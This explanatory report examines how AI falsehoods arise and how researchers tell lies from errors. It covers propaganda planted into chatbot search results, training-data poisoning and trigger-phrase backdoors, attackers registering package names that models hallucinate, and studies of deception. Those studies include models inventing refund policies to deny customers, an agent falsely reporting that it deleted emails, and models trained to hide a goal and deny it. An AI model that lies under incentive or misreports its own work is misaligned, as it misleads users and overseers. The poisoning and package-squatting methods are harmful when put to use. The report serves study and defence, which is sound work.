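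The chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, all six corrected the false premise. They were also less likely than the first page of ordinary search results to show users only the falsehood. The AI summaries were more likely to do this than ordinary results, and Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the claims.

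| | NewsGuard, early 2025 | Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 45, a third of them malign | 13, ten of them on narrow claims | 30, none malign |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| What counted as failure | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | Confirming the claim | Anything short of a clear debunking |
| Share of failures | 33% | 5% | About 25% |

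NPR used the strictest standard, counting "muddled" answers as failures, so the last row does not show a trend. Meta AI, for example, repeated a story about Ukrainian soldiers overstaying in France and credited it to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It did not warn until the sixth paragraph that official confirmation was missing. An answer like this might have passed under Alyukov and colleagues' definition.

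Google objected that people rarely ask such questions and that many "failed" answers gave useful context and links. The first objection applies to all three tests, which show what happens when someone asks about known propaganda but not how often people ask.

### Was it planted, or was there a gap?

Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that successful grooming would make Pravda sites appear in answers to all kinds of prompts. The sites appeared only for narrow ones, so the researchers blamed gaps in coverage. Their result is evidence against the idea that volume alone has skewed what chatbots say about the war in general. It is much weaker evidence against planting that works through web search, because a chatbot is most likely to use a planted page when no other page competes with it. The Apollo 9 wristband didn't exist, so nobody except its sellers had written about it.

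Alyukov and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that a campaign could target gaps in coverage, but argue that the Pravda network doesn't seem to, since it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the subject. That is a fair argument about the network's strategy, but it doesn't settle what caused an AI's answer, because a network that publishes millions of articles will fill some gaps without targeting them.

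A gap and a planted page can both be necessary. The gap explains why the chatbot found nothing better, and the planting explains why it found that particular falsehood and not some other one, or nothing. Showing what each contributed would take an experiment that changes one at a time. A company that controls the search index could ask the same question many times with the suspect pages present, then with those pages removed, and then with the pages restored and a reliable article added:

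- If the falsehood disappears when the pages do, they caused it.
- If it also disappears once the reliable article is there, the gap was a cause as well.
- If it survives the removal of the pages, the model found the claim elsewhere, learned it in training or made it up.

For the Pravda network, the removal would have to include the Russian state media it copies, or the chatbot could find the same claim at its source.

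People who can't edit a search index can still plant a false claim in it by publishing one that appears nowhere else. Thomas Germain's made-up hot-dog title is convincing evidence of planting, because no earlier page could have carried the claim. The Pravda studies couldn't rule out earlier sources in this way. NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in answers where Anthropic's Claude failed to debunk a claim than in those where it succeeded. That is consistent with planting, but Claude may also have used those sources because it found few others.

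NewsGuard found Microsoft's Copilot citing a site called AmigoNews.net for the false claim that eight million Taiwanese had signed a petition against their president. Viginum had identified the site as one of 13 fake news outlets run by employees of Chinese state media. That connection is strong evidence of intent to deceive, but it doesn't prove that the site caused Copilot's answer, because outlets openly run by the Chinese state also made the claim.

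### Poisoned training data

Deliberately adding misleading material to training text is called data poisoning. Removing a page from search does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Poisoning can also happen indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* reports that Wikipedia contributors have repeatedly cited Pravda sites. Developers commonly train on Wikipedia, so a claim from those sites could reach a model even if the developer had filtered out the network's own pages.

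Laboratory experiments suggest that poisoning a model's training data may not take much text. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation. The model became more likely to produce harmful medical errors, but it scored as well as a clean model on standard medical tests. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents could make a model produce gibberish whenever its prompt contained a chosen phrase. The number stayed about the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones had trained on far more clean text.

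Both teams put the poisoned text into the training set themselves, so they didn't test whether it would get past a developer's filters. It is also much easier to train a model to produce gibberish after a rare phrase than to give a false answer to a common question, where the poisoned text has to outweigh all the true text on the subject in the training data. Poisoning should therefore work best on obscure topics, where it would be hard to distinguish from a data void.

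Governments can slant training text without trying to influence models. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than when asked in English. The researchers attribute this to state control of the Chinese press, and they found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. Those governments presumably wanted to influence human readers, and the slant in the models' answers was a by-product. By contrast, the political scientist Morgan Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles in a model's training data may greatly improve how it handles false claims.

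### Invented software packages

Attackers can also exploit errors they didn't cause. Programmers build software largely from packages, ready-made components that anyone can publish in public registries. A model that writes code sometimes hallucinates the name of a package that doesn't exist. Usually the programmer just gets an error message. But if an attacker notices the invented name and publishes a malicious package under it, the next person or AI agent to follow the model's suggestion will install the malicious code.

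In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. Together, the models produced 205,474 different nonexistent package names.

An attacker who exploits invented package names needs one that models will repeat. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to invented packages and ran each one ten more times. The same name reappeared in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. Many invented names are therefore stable enough for an attacker to predict, unlike random guesses such as the three different birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave. The tested models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates may be quite different for current ones.

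Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, showed in 2024 that people install such packages. Lanyado registered an empty, harmless package under a name that models often invented, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months.

The model's output is the same before and after an attacker registers a package name the model invented. Before registration, the recommendation is an accidental falsehood, and anyone who looks up the package will find that it doesn't exist. Afterwards, the same check appears to confirm the model's advice. The signs of deliberate harm are then in the registry, in the package's contents and the record of who uploaded it and when.

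## Can a model lie, and how would anyone tell a lie from an error?

When a person plants a falsehood or exploits a hallucinated package name, investigators can look for traces outside the model, such as web pages or upload records. A lie that began with the model would leave no such traces, so the evidence would have to come from the model's other answers, its written reasoning or its internal activity.

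A model's statement is a lie if it contradicts what the model represents as true, and if misleading someone serves a goal. Testers therefore need evidence that the model represented the truth and that the falsehood served a goal. Researchers disagree about whether deception requires both conditions, and some deny that language models can lie at all.

### An invented citation under rival definitions

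Suppose a student asks a chatbot for a study on a supplement and gets the title, authors and year of a paper that doesn't exist.

In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) adapt a definition from psychology and treat deception as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate information to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. By this definition, the invented paper is deceptive only if the model represents it as nonexistent and cites it on purpose. A model that fills a gap with a plausible reference is not deceiving the student, even if it badly misleads them. The definition is close to the everyday idea of lying, but it is hard to apply because both the belief and the purpose are hidden.

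Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, define deception without reference to the model's purpose. Borrowing from research on animal signals, they call an output deceptive if it gives the recipient a belief that differs from the model's own, the recipient acts reasonably on that belief, and the action does or could benefit the model. In their discussion of invented citations, a fake citation is an error if the model had no access to real references, even if it happens to impress the user. It is deception if the model produces such citations reliably, produces them more often when they bring a greater benefit, and changes what users do as a result.

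This definition doesn't depend on intention, but it still depends on the model having beliefs, because it compares them with the recipient's. The requirement about benefit can at least be tested. Naboulsi's post-trained models fabricated citations far more often than base models did, but not most often where the incentive to fabricate was greatest, so they don't clearly meet that requirement.

Shi and colleagues place deception on a scale from behavioural, in which misleading output is a side effect of training, to strategic, in which the model selects misleading output to advance an objective. Their standard example of behavioural deception is an invented citation, because training rewarded fluent text that looks like a citation. Evidence that the model invented the paper to seem credible would move the example towards the strategic end. A case can fall in between if a weak goal only partly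 influences the output. A scale is probably more realistic than a yes-or-no definition, but anyone who has to separate lies from accidents must still decide where on it lying begins.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, argue that the model's falsehoods are bullshit rather than errors or lies. They take the term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose account Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes. A liar misrepresents the facts or their own beliefs about them, whereas a bullshitter misrepresents what they are up to and may even say something true. Hicks and colleagues argue that language models are indifferent to truth in an important way. On this view, the same process produces real and invented citations, and an invented one is neither a failed attempt at the truth nor a lie.

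Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, accepts that models can make statements without first assessing whether they are true, but argues that suitable guardrails can prevent this. One such guardrail would be to have a chatbot look up every paper before citing it. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called “Bullshit”* and *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* object that Frankfurt's concept of bullshit applies only to agents, and that language models aren't agents. If they aren't, they probably can't lie in the ordinary sense either.

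Indifference to the truth is a good description of a model that fills in a missing reference. It fits less well when a model answers correctly if asked neutrally but falsely when the falsehood is useful, because that model had access to the truth. Hicks and colleagues could reply that having access to the truth isn't the same as caring about it, but a tester can look for access without settling what it would mean for a model to care.

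### Comparing answers with and without pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, infer what a model believes from its answers when it has no reason to lie. They use about 1,500 examples, each based on a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. For each example, they:

1. give the model a prompt with an incentive to misstate the fact, for instance in a press statement;
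2. ask about the fact neutrally three times, with two further indirect questions if it is a yes-or-no matter;
3. use a second model to work out what position each answer takes;
4. count a lie if the neutral answers are consistent and the answer under pressure contradicts them.

Evasive answers don't count as lies, and neither do false answers from a model that contradicts itself when asked neutrally. A model that repeats a myth under pressure is inaccurate but honest if it also states that myth consistently when asked neutrally.

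Ren and colleagues list lie rates for ten models, ranging from 26.6% of examples for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). All these models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems.

To check the method, Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automatic labels matched theirs 86.4% of the time. They also took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether its earlier answers had been truthful. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time.

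The benchmark detects contradictions better than it establishes motives. Ren and colleagues' definition of lying includes an intention to make the recipient believe the statement, but they write that intention into the scenarios and don't test for it. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the benchmark's six types of prompt, and in one of them the user asks for disinformation. A model that complies contradicts its own belief, but the user is the one trying to mislead readers.

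Even the contradiction can be an error rather than a lie. Simhi and colleagues' models gave wrong answers to questions they had answered correctly six times out of six, just because the surrounding text had changed. A pressure prompt also changes the surrounding text, so it could cause the same kind of error. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) concludes more generally that false, persistent or self-contradictory answers don't establish intent, and that testers also need to vary the incentive and check what information the model could access.

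### Does the falsehood follow the incentive?

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests for deception in simulated customer service. In one case, a customer has a right to a refund to their original payment method, but the company would rather keep the money. The model first sees the policy and the customer's record and answers a neutral question about what the customer should get. Its later conversation counts only if it answers correctly.

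The same model then deals with a simulated customer under different instructions. In one version, it has a private business objective that favours the company but no instruction to lie. In another, it has instructions to deny the entitlement and give a false explanation. A control version has no conflict of interest. A judge model counts a lie only if it can quote the false claim from the conversation.

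Across 18 models, about a quarter of the conversations with an incentive alone contained a lie, compared with about 69% of those with an instruction to lie. The averages conceal large differences, as these results with initially distrustful customers show:

| Model | Lied with an incentive only | Lied when told to |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.6% | 35.9% |
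| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 35.9% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.1% | 85.9% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash lied mostly when instructed to, so the company is responsible for the aim of deceiving the customer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in more than half of its conversations without being instructed to lie. The company's objective gave it a reason to deny the refund, but the model came up with the false claim itself.

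Many of these lies resemble invented citations. In every field except debt collection, 82% to 96% of the lies Liu and colleagues analysed involved a false policy, such as a made-up rule about opened packages. Unlike the student's chatbot, these models could consult the real policy and had already applied it correctly, so ignorance is a much less likely explanation.

Distraction is harder to exclude, because the business objective adds text that might confuse the model. The neutral question shows that the model could work out the entitlement, but not that it did so again during the conversation. A stronger test would add two versions, one with irrelevant instructions of the same length and one with an incentive that favours the customer. If only the company's incentive produced false denials, distraction would be an unlikely cause. The results are also limited to English-language cases with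 yes-or-no entitlements and a simulated customer.

Wu and colleagues look for lies when nobody has given the model an incentive to lie. They give a model a list of facts about who can contact whom, and ask whether the first person in a chain can reach the last. Some chains are complete and some have one missing link. They calculate two scores from the answers.

The intention score measures whether the model favours one kind of answer. It is the logarithm of the model's accuracy on complete chains divided by its accuracy on broken ones. A model that is right on 90% of complete chains but only 45% of broken ones gets log(0.90/0.45) = 0.69, which indicates a tendency to invent links. Wu and colleagues also ask each question in reverse to cancel out any general preference for "yes" or "no".

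The behaviour score measures self-contradiction. After a long question about a broken chain, the model gets a shorter one that depends on the same missing link. The score is the proportion of cases in which it gets the long question wrong and the short one right. Wu and colleagues treat the short answer as the model's belief, following a principle from psychology that simple questions are more likely than complex ones to reveal what someone believes.

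Both scores rose as the chains grew longer, and the two were correlated across 16 models from 2025 and earlier. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that systematic hallucination could produce a high intention score and limited ability a high behaviour score, but they regard high values on both as strong evidence of deception. That conclusion is doubtful, because a model that loses track of long chains and assumes by default that they are complete would also score high on both, and would do worse on longer chains. It is also unclear what goal a false answer about strangers' contacts would serve.

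### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a customer service model wrote that a customer should get a refund and then planned how to deny it, that would be more direct evidence of both its belief and its goal than any comparison between its answers.

A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Shi and colleagues note that training rewards explanations that sound plausible, whether or not they are accurate. A lack of incriminating reasoning is therefore weak evidence of honesty. An explicit plan to mislead is stronger evidence of deception, especially if the model then carries it out, but Chen and colleagues consider it uncertain whether such passages amount to real intention.

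A more practical problem is access to the model's reasoning. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* distinguishes systems that show their full reasoning from those that show a summary or nothing. A summary includes only selected claims, so it could omit the sentence that would show whether the model lied. Ren and colleagues point out that tests based on reasoning therefore can't cover every model, whereas their own method needs only the answers.

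### Inferring intent over a long task

A model has few chances to cover up an earlier failure when it is asked only one question. *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a consulting project of 14 connected tasks for a start-up. One model does the work and another supervises it. The simulation adds pressure through unexpected events, such as investors threatening to withdraw $500,000 unless a report is ready in two weeks. Afterwards, a third model reads the whole history, uses a list of indicators to mark each exchange as deceptive or not, and rates the severity from 0 to 4, partly by how deliberate the deception seems.

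Across 11 models from 2024 and 2025, the auditor marked between 21.4% (Claude Sonnet 4) and 79.3% (DeepSeek V3-0324) of exchanges as deceptive. In further tests on two models, deception generally became more common as pressure rose, but GPT-4o's rate fell at the highest level, where its replies often included statements about being honest and reliable. The auditor found 7.1% more deception when it had the full history than when it saw only the step after each event.

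This design shows when false reports appear, but it gives much weaker evidence of lying. Nobody checked what the working model represented as true. The auditor inferred deception from a setting that gave the model a reason to please its supervisor, but a model that hallucinated market figures could produce much the same record.

Pressure and ignorance can also rise together. In the mild version of one type of event, the model learns that part of a survey is missing, while in the most severe version it learns that all the primary research has been lost. Even a model with no wish to please anyone might invent more in the most severe version, because it has less information.

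In one of Xu and colleagues' cases, the supervisor repeatedly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to give a round number when citing documents. The model kept failing to do so, then claimed to have "internalized" the requirement while still citing incorrectly. Xu and colleagues see an intent to misrepresent its compliance. But models also learn to produce reassuring replies to criticism, and that habit would explain the claim equally well. Asking the model neutrally whether its citations met the requirement would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

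*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) relies less on the setting. Its agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, under pressures such as orders from an authority or corrupted files. An auditor compares what the agent tells the user with what its tools had returned by that point. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro ran out of permitted searches and deleted no emails, then reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones.

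The auditor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, classified 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs as deceptive, compared with 15.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.7% for GPT-6 Astra and none for Claude Opus 5. These figures exclude runs it couldn't classify, which made up about 15% of GPT-6 Astra's runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash was also one of the tested models, and its own rate was 16.5%.

Zhang and colleagues say they judge reports, not intent. Their record establishes that the agent had received information contradicting its report, which an ordinary hallucination test doesn't establish. But the agent could still have lost track of a failed step and described its plan as if it had carried it out.

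A follow-up experiment shows how easily a test's setting can suggest the wrong cause for a deceptive report. Zhang and colleagues reran 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had given a deceptive report after receiving an order from an authority at the start, but this time they delayed the order. With a delay of two turns, every agent received the order, and the auditor judged 12 of 23 runs deceptive. Some of the drop may be chance, since the researchers had chosen tasks where the first result was deceptive. With a delay of 15 turns, many agents finished before the order arrived. The auditor still judged six runs deceptive, and in four of them the agent had never received the order, so it could not have been the motive.

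### Probing internal activations

As a model processes text, it computes many numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on these numbers to predict a property of the text, such as whether a statement is a lie. In principle, a probe could distinguish between two models that produce the same sentence, one honestly and the other dishonestly.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, train probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model believes to be false, regardless of whether the model means to deceive. They attribute a belief to a model on any of three grounds: the conversation contains clear evidence for it, the model states it when the pressure is removed, or the model's training required it to absorb the belief. They train the probes on 163,016 conversations in which the text alone shows whether the final reply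 is a knowing falsehood, then test them on cases where the text can't show this.

One test used models trained, either by the researchers running it or by others, to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. The same denial can be true from one such model and false from another. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen lie a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. The probes' AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for the last.

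One of the models recommended a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, but only to business customers. The probe caught 94% of its false denials of this goal to those customers, while wrongly flagging 2% of honest denials. It flagged only 2% of the model's denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts with free users "believes" it has no such goal. If so, a model's beliefs can vary with context, and a tester has to establish what it represents in the same context as the suspected lie.

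The probes also did well on politically sensitive questions, scoring at least 0.98 on all but the smallest of the Chinese-developed models. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues used only the answers that a judge model rated clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. In the hidden-goal test, they kept only the false denials that a separate check of the model's reasoning had flagged and the honest denials it had not flagged. Both choices probably made the lies easier to detect.

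In the hidden-goal test, questioning the model detected lies about as well as the probe did. Hollinsworth and colleagues followed each denial with a question about whether it was truthful, and measured how strongly the model leaned towards admitting a lie. The median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe. The probe may still be useful where a model won't admit anything, but this result doesn't show that activations contain evidence that questioning can't provide.

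*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) gives more reason for caution. It compares 2,000 probes and finds that system prompt design explains 70.6% of the variation in their performance. Picking the best all-purpose probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while matching probes to particular types of deception could improve it by 0.108. Matching helps only if the tester knows in advance what type of lie to expect.

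Probes can also fail when a model has learned to deceive in a different way from the examples used to train the probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites earlier scores of 0.96 to 0.999 on new cases for probes trained on instructed honesty and deception. It also cites an average of 0.376, worse than guessing, outside the probes' original domain after models had undergone reward-based training. In the paper's own experiments, probes trained on a mixture of compliant and deceptive contexts scored 1.000, even on a model that had learned through rewards to answer falsely. The earlier probes had learned the wrong way to read information that was still present in the model.

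Zhang and colleagues' probe has a different limitation. They fed the agents' transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probe on that model's activations. It scored 0.979 on false reports by Gemini agents. But GLM's activations reflect what GLM extracts from the transcript, not what Gemini represented as true. The result supports automatic checking of reports against records, but it is much weaker evidence that a probe can detect a hidden belief.

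### Why a good detector can still be wrong most of the time

A high AUROC doesn't show how often an accusation of lying will be correct, because that also depends on how common lies are. Suppose 100 of 10,000 false statements are lies and the rest are errors. A detector that catches 90% of the lies but wrongly flags 5% of the errors would flag 90 lies and 495 errors, so only about 15% of the statements it flagged would be lies.

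The general formula is:

share of flagged statements that are lies = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

Here s is the share of lies that the detector catches, f is the share of errors it wrongly flags as lies, and b is the share of falsehoods that are lies. With b at 1%, there are 99 errors for every lie, so even a small f produces many false accusations. For half of the flagged statements to be lies, this detector would have to flag no more than about 0.9% of errors. For nine in ten to be lies, the limit would be about 0.1%.

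The table applies the published results for two probes to the same 10,000 falsehoods.

| Detector | Lies caught | Errors flagged | Share of flags that are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Zhang and colleagues' probe, 1% false alarms | 19 | 99 | 16% |
| The same probe, 2% false alarms | 57 | 198 | 22% |
| The same probe, 5% false alarms | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe on the Bird Labs model | 94 | 198 | 32% |

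These figures are probably too favourable. Zhang and colleagues set their false-alarm rates per turn, but their agents took 16 turns on average. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a 2% rate per turn would give a 28% chance of at least one in a 16-turn run. Neither team measured false alarms on innocent factual errors, which a lie detector must not flag. A probe that responds to falsehood in general, rather than specifically to lying, might flag far more of these errors.

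The 1% is an assumption, and benchmark results can't replace it, because they measure how often models lie in situations designed to elicit lies. If 10% of the falsehoods were lies, the detector in the example would flag 900 lies and 450 errors, so two-thirds of its flags would be correct. Detectors are therefore more useful where there is already reason to suspect a lie, such as when a customer service model's instructions reward it for refusing refunds.

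The detector in the example is much more reliable when it doesn't flag a statement than when it does. Only ten of the 9,415 unflagged statements are lies. It would be sensible to treat a flag as a reason for a second test, such as asking the same question with the incentive removed. If the second test were just as accurate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, both would flag about 81 lies and 25 errors, so 77% of the remaining accusations would be correct. Two probes trained on similar examples would probably share many mistakes, so a second probe would add less than a test using a different kind of evidence.

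## How does medicine sort slips, lapses, mistakes and violations?

When a patient receives the wrong dose, investigators can't tell from the number on the prescription what the doctor meant. Someone testing a chatbot for lies has much the same problem, but the investigators can usually ask the doctor. Much patient safety research uses a classification by the British psychologist James Reason, which sorts unsafe acts by what the person intended and distinguishes breaking a rule from wanting to do harm.

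### Four questions about an unsafe act

Reason explains the classification in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*. He begins with three questions about intention, and a fourth picks out violations:

1. Did the person intend to act? If not, the movement was involuntary and doesn't count as an error.
2. Did the action go as planned? If not, it was a slip or a lapse.
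3. Did the plan achieve its aim? If not, it was probably a mistake, meaning that the plan itself was inadequate.
4. Did the person knowingly break a rule? If so, it was a violation, whether or not the plan worked.

Reason illustrates these errors with four examples involving medicines. A physician who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip. A nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse, assuming the nurse forgot. If the nurse had decided to deal with an emergency first, the delay would have been part of a plan.

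Mistakes can be rule-based or knowledge-based. Suppose a physician knows that a patient's kidney problems call for a different dose of an antibiotic, but uses the wrong formula to calculate it. That is a rule-based mistake, because the physician recognised the situation but applied the wrong rule. A junior doctor who doesn't know that kidney disease affects the dose makes a knowledge-based mistake. The patient may get the same overdose in both cases, but the physician needs the right formula, while the junior doctor first needs to learn that the dose depends on kidney function.

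A rule-based mistake can also come from a rule that normally works. During a flu epidemic, a GP may assume that a feverish child has flu and miss meningitis. The rule may also have been bad from the start. A technician rewiring a signal box shortly before the Clapham rail disaster habitually bent old wires back instead of removing them.

Reason thinks nearly all these errors involve what he calls under-specification. When something the correct action depends on is missing, such as attention, a memory or a piece of knowledge, the mind falls back on a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context, much as a language model supplies a plausible birthday when it doesn't know the real one.

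The harm an error causes is a poor guide to its class. In 1982, six people died in Wales when a bus driver tried to take a double-decker under a low railway bridge on a route he normally drove in a single-decker. Reason classes this as the most common kind of absent-minded slip, in which a strong habit takes over. He warns that managers, journalists and lawyers tend to assume that a terrible result had an equally terrible cause. *Why Do Errors Happen?*, a chapter of the American report *To Err Is Human*, also cautions against equating "slip" with "minor".

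The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a simpler version of the classification after finding that researchers used the same words in different ways. *Towards an International Classification for Patient Safety* (Runciman, Hibbert and colleagues, 2009) reports that one survey found 17 definitions of error and another review found 24. WHO's *Conceptual Framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009) defines an error as a "failure to carry out a planned action as intended" or the "application of an incorrect plan". The first half covers slips and lapses, and the second covers mistakes. A violation is a "deliberate deviation from an operating procedure, standard or rule".

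### Why people break rules

In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, the next chapter of his book, Reason describes most violations as "deliberate but non-malevolent". The person means to depart from the rule but doesn't want the bad outcome that sometimes follows. He distinguishes three common kinds by motive:

- Routine violations are habitual shortcuts, like the muddy track that walkers wear across a park because the paved path takes longer.
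- Optimising violations serve a personal aim that has little to do with the task, such as the thrill of driving fast.
- Necessary violations, also called situational ones, happen when people can't do the job within the rules.

Reason's example of a necessary violation comes from British Rail, which forbade workers to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing them together. Some couplings were too short to connect except when the wagons met and compressed the buffers. The only immediate way to join those wagons was to stand between them, and every year some workers died doing so.

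Jones, Phipps and Ashcroft (2018), in *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, found similar behaviour in community pharmacies. They interviewed 24 staff in England and Wales about times they had broken procedures, and identified 31 violations. Fourteen were routine, such as dispensing from unsigned prescriptions. Eight were situational, such as skipping steps in an accuracy check because of a heavy workload and too few staff. Four were optimising, including repeated sales of a short-term medicine to the same customer. The other five were exceptional, occurring in rare or emergency situations, such as supplying out-of-date controlled drugs to a patient who urgently needed end-of-life care.

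Staff chose which incidents to describe, so these numbers don't show how often each kind occurs. The motives in these incidents varied widely. Some staff were protecting a patient, some were protecting sales, and one pharmacist reluctantly obeyed an area manager's instruction not to report an error.

A violation often does no harm until an error follows it. One pharmacist told Jones and colleagues about working while patients queued and some reached over to pick up medicines. Unable to make a full accuracy check, the pharmacist held up a box of metformin, a diabetes drug, and asked a patient whether they had taken it before. The patient said yes, but the tablets were 500 milligrams and should have been 850. The pharmacist knowingly cut the check short but did not mean to supply the wrong strength.

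### Sabotage needs a class of its own

Reason also asks whether people who break a good rule do so because they want to damage the system. If so, he calls the act "malvention" or sabotage and leaves it largely outside his book. WHO also lists sabotage and criminal acts separately from routine violations and reckless behaviour. Runciman and colleagues write that violations are "usually intentional, though rarely malicious".

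| Class | Did the action go as planned? | Did the person knowingly break a rule? | Did the person want the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip or lapse | No | No | No |
| Mistake | Yes | No | No |
| Violation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sabotage | Yes | Usually | Yes |

Deliberate AI falsehoods correspond to sabotage rather than to medical violations. Whoever planted the claims about the Apollo 9 wristband wanted shoppers to believe them, whereas the pharmacist who cut a check short didn't want the patient to get the wrong tablets. Skipping a planned accuracy test to meet a launch date would be closer to a violation, because the developer's decision is deliberate but any resulting falsehoods are accidental. Medicine's list of errors and violations therefore needs sabotage added as a class before anyone can use it to sort AI falsehoods.

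The match with sabotage is imperfect. A saboteur wants to cause harm, while a seller of useless supplements may want only the money. The two match if the false belief itself counts as the harm, because the seller needs the buyer to hold it.

Someone can also spread disinformation without breaking any rule, for example by publishing a lie on their own website. Reason's scheme includes a similar case, in which British railway staff in a dispute would "work to rule", following every regulation and taking every break until trains across the country were in the wrong places. He distinguishes this from sabotage because the staff wanted disruption and not damage, but they still caused trouble on purpose. Checking only for broken rules will therefore miss some disinformation, and investigators also have to ask what the person was trying to achieve.

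Not everyone in medicine uses "violation" as Reason does. *Intentionally harmful violations and patient safety* (2009) applies it to Harold Shipman, an English doctor who murdered about 250 patients. WHO's definition, taken literally, would also include him, because poisoning a patient is a deliberate deviation from a standard. The disagreement matters in practice because some health services investigate deliberate harm separately. Under *National Adverse Events*, the policy of New Zealand's Health Quality & Safety Commission, they handle it and criminal acts in a separate process, which may involve regulators. The Shipman paper argues, however, that understanding how he killed so many people, and making health care safer as a result, requires the methods that investigators developed for patient safety.

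A separate process can also leave a gap. *Health care serial murder* (Kizer and Yorker, 2010) calls such killings a "patient safety orphan" and describes how hard they are to confirm. *Brave Clarice*, a review of cases, argues that safety efforts have failed to stop these killers, who benefit from people's trust in clinicians and from a "no blame" culture around incidents. A cluster of unexpected deaths may be the first sign of either a faulty pump or a murderer, so whoever notices it has to start investigating before knowing which process applies.

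### A remedy for each class

The remedies differ because the causes differ. The physician who wrote 5 milligrams already knew that the right dose was 0.5, so more teaching would achieve little. Reason describes absent-mindedness as a side effect of skill, since practised people carry out routine tasks largely without thinking. A second person's check can catch the slip. So can prescribing software that won't continue until someone corrects a tenfold overdose, an example of what safety specialists call a forcing function.

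Design can also make slips less likely. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* describes how to count ordering errors automatically by looking for orders that clinicians withdraw and then re-enter. The count can include mistakes as well as slips, so for medication errors the researchers interview the clinicians to tell faulty plans from sound plans carried out wrongly. Researchers have used one version of the method to test whether showing a patient's photograph in the electronic record reduces orders for the wrong patient.

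Those safeguards may not catch a mistake. If the junior doctor prescribes the usual dose because they don't know how kidney disease affects it, they write the prescription they intended. A colleague who checks only that the pharmacy supplied the prescribed amount will find nothing wrong, and software that looks for unusually large doses may not flag it either. Training could fill the gap in knowledge. A decision aid that takes the patient's kidney function and calculates the dose would help both this doctor and the physician who has the wrong formula.

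People who commit violations usually know the rule and have a motive for breaking it. Reason therefore recommends making compliance more attractive, mainly by writing procedures that work and describe the quickest way to do the job. In one survey he cites, petrochemical workers said that if they followed the procedures to the letter, the job wouldn't get done. A pharmacist told Jones and colleagues that following procedures strictly might not always be in the patient's best interest.

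He supports this advice with a study of 182 operators on a North Sea platform. Four factors together predicted 64% of the variation in rule-breaking: how likely operators thought they were to break rules, whether they saw an opportunity to work in a better way, how skilled they felt, and how well they planned the work. A model based on supervision and punishment predicted only 20%, and the two models combined predicted 67%.

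This is reasonable evidence against relying on punishment, but it doesn't show that better rules would have the large effect Reason expects. One of the four factors is people's own forecast of their behaviour, which unsurprisingly predicts that behaviour but doesn't help a manager decide what to change. The study also measured how well the factors predicted violations, not whether changing them affected violations. Findings from an oil platform may not apply to hospitals, where staff may break a rule because a patient is in pain.

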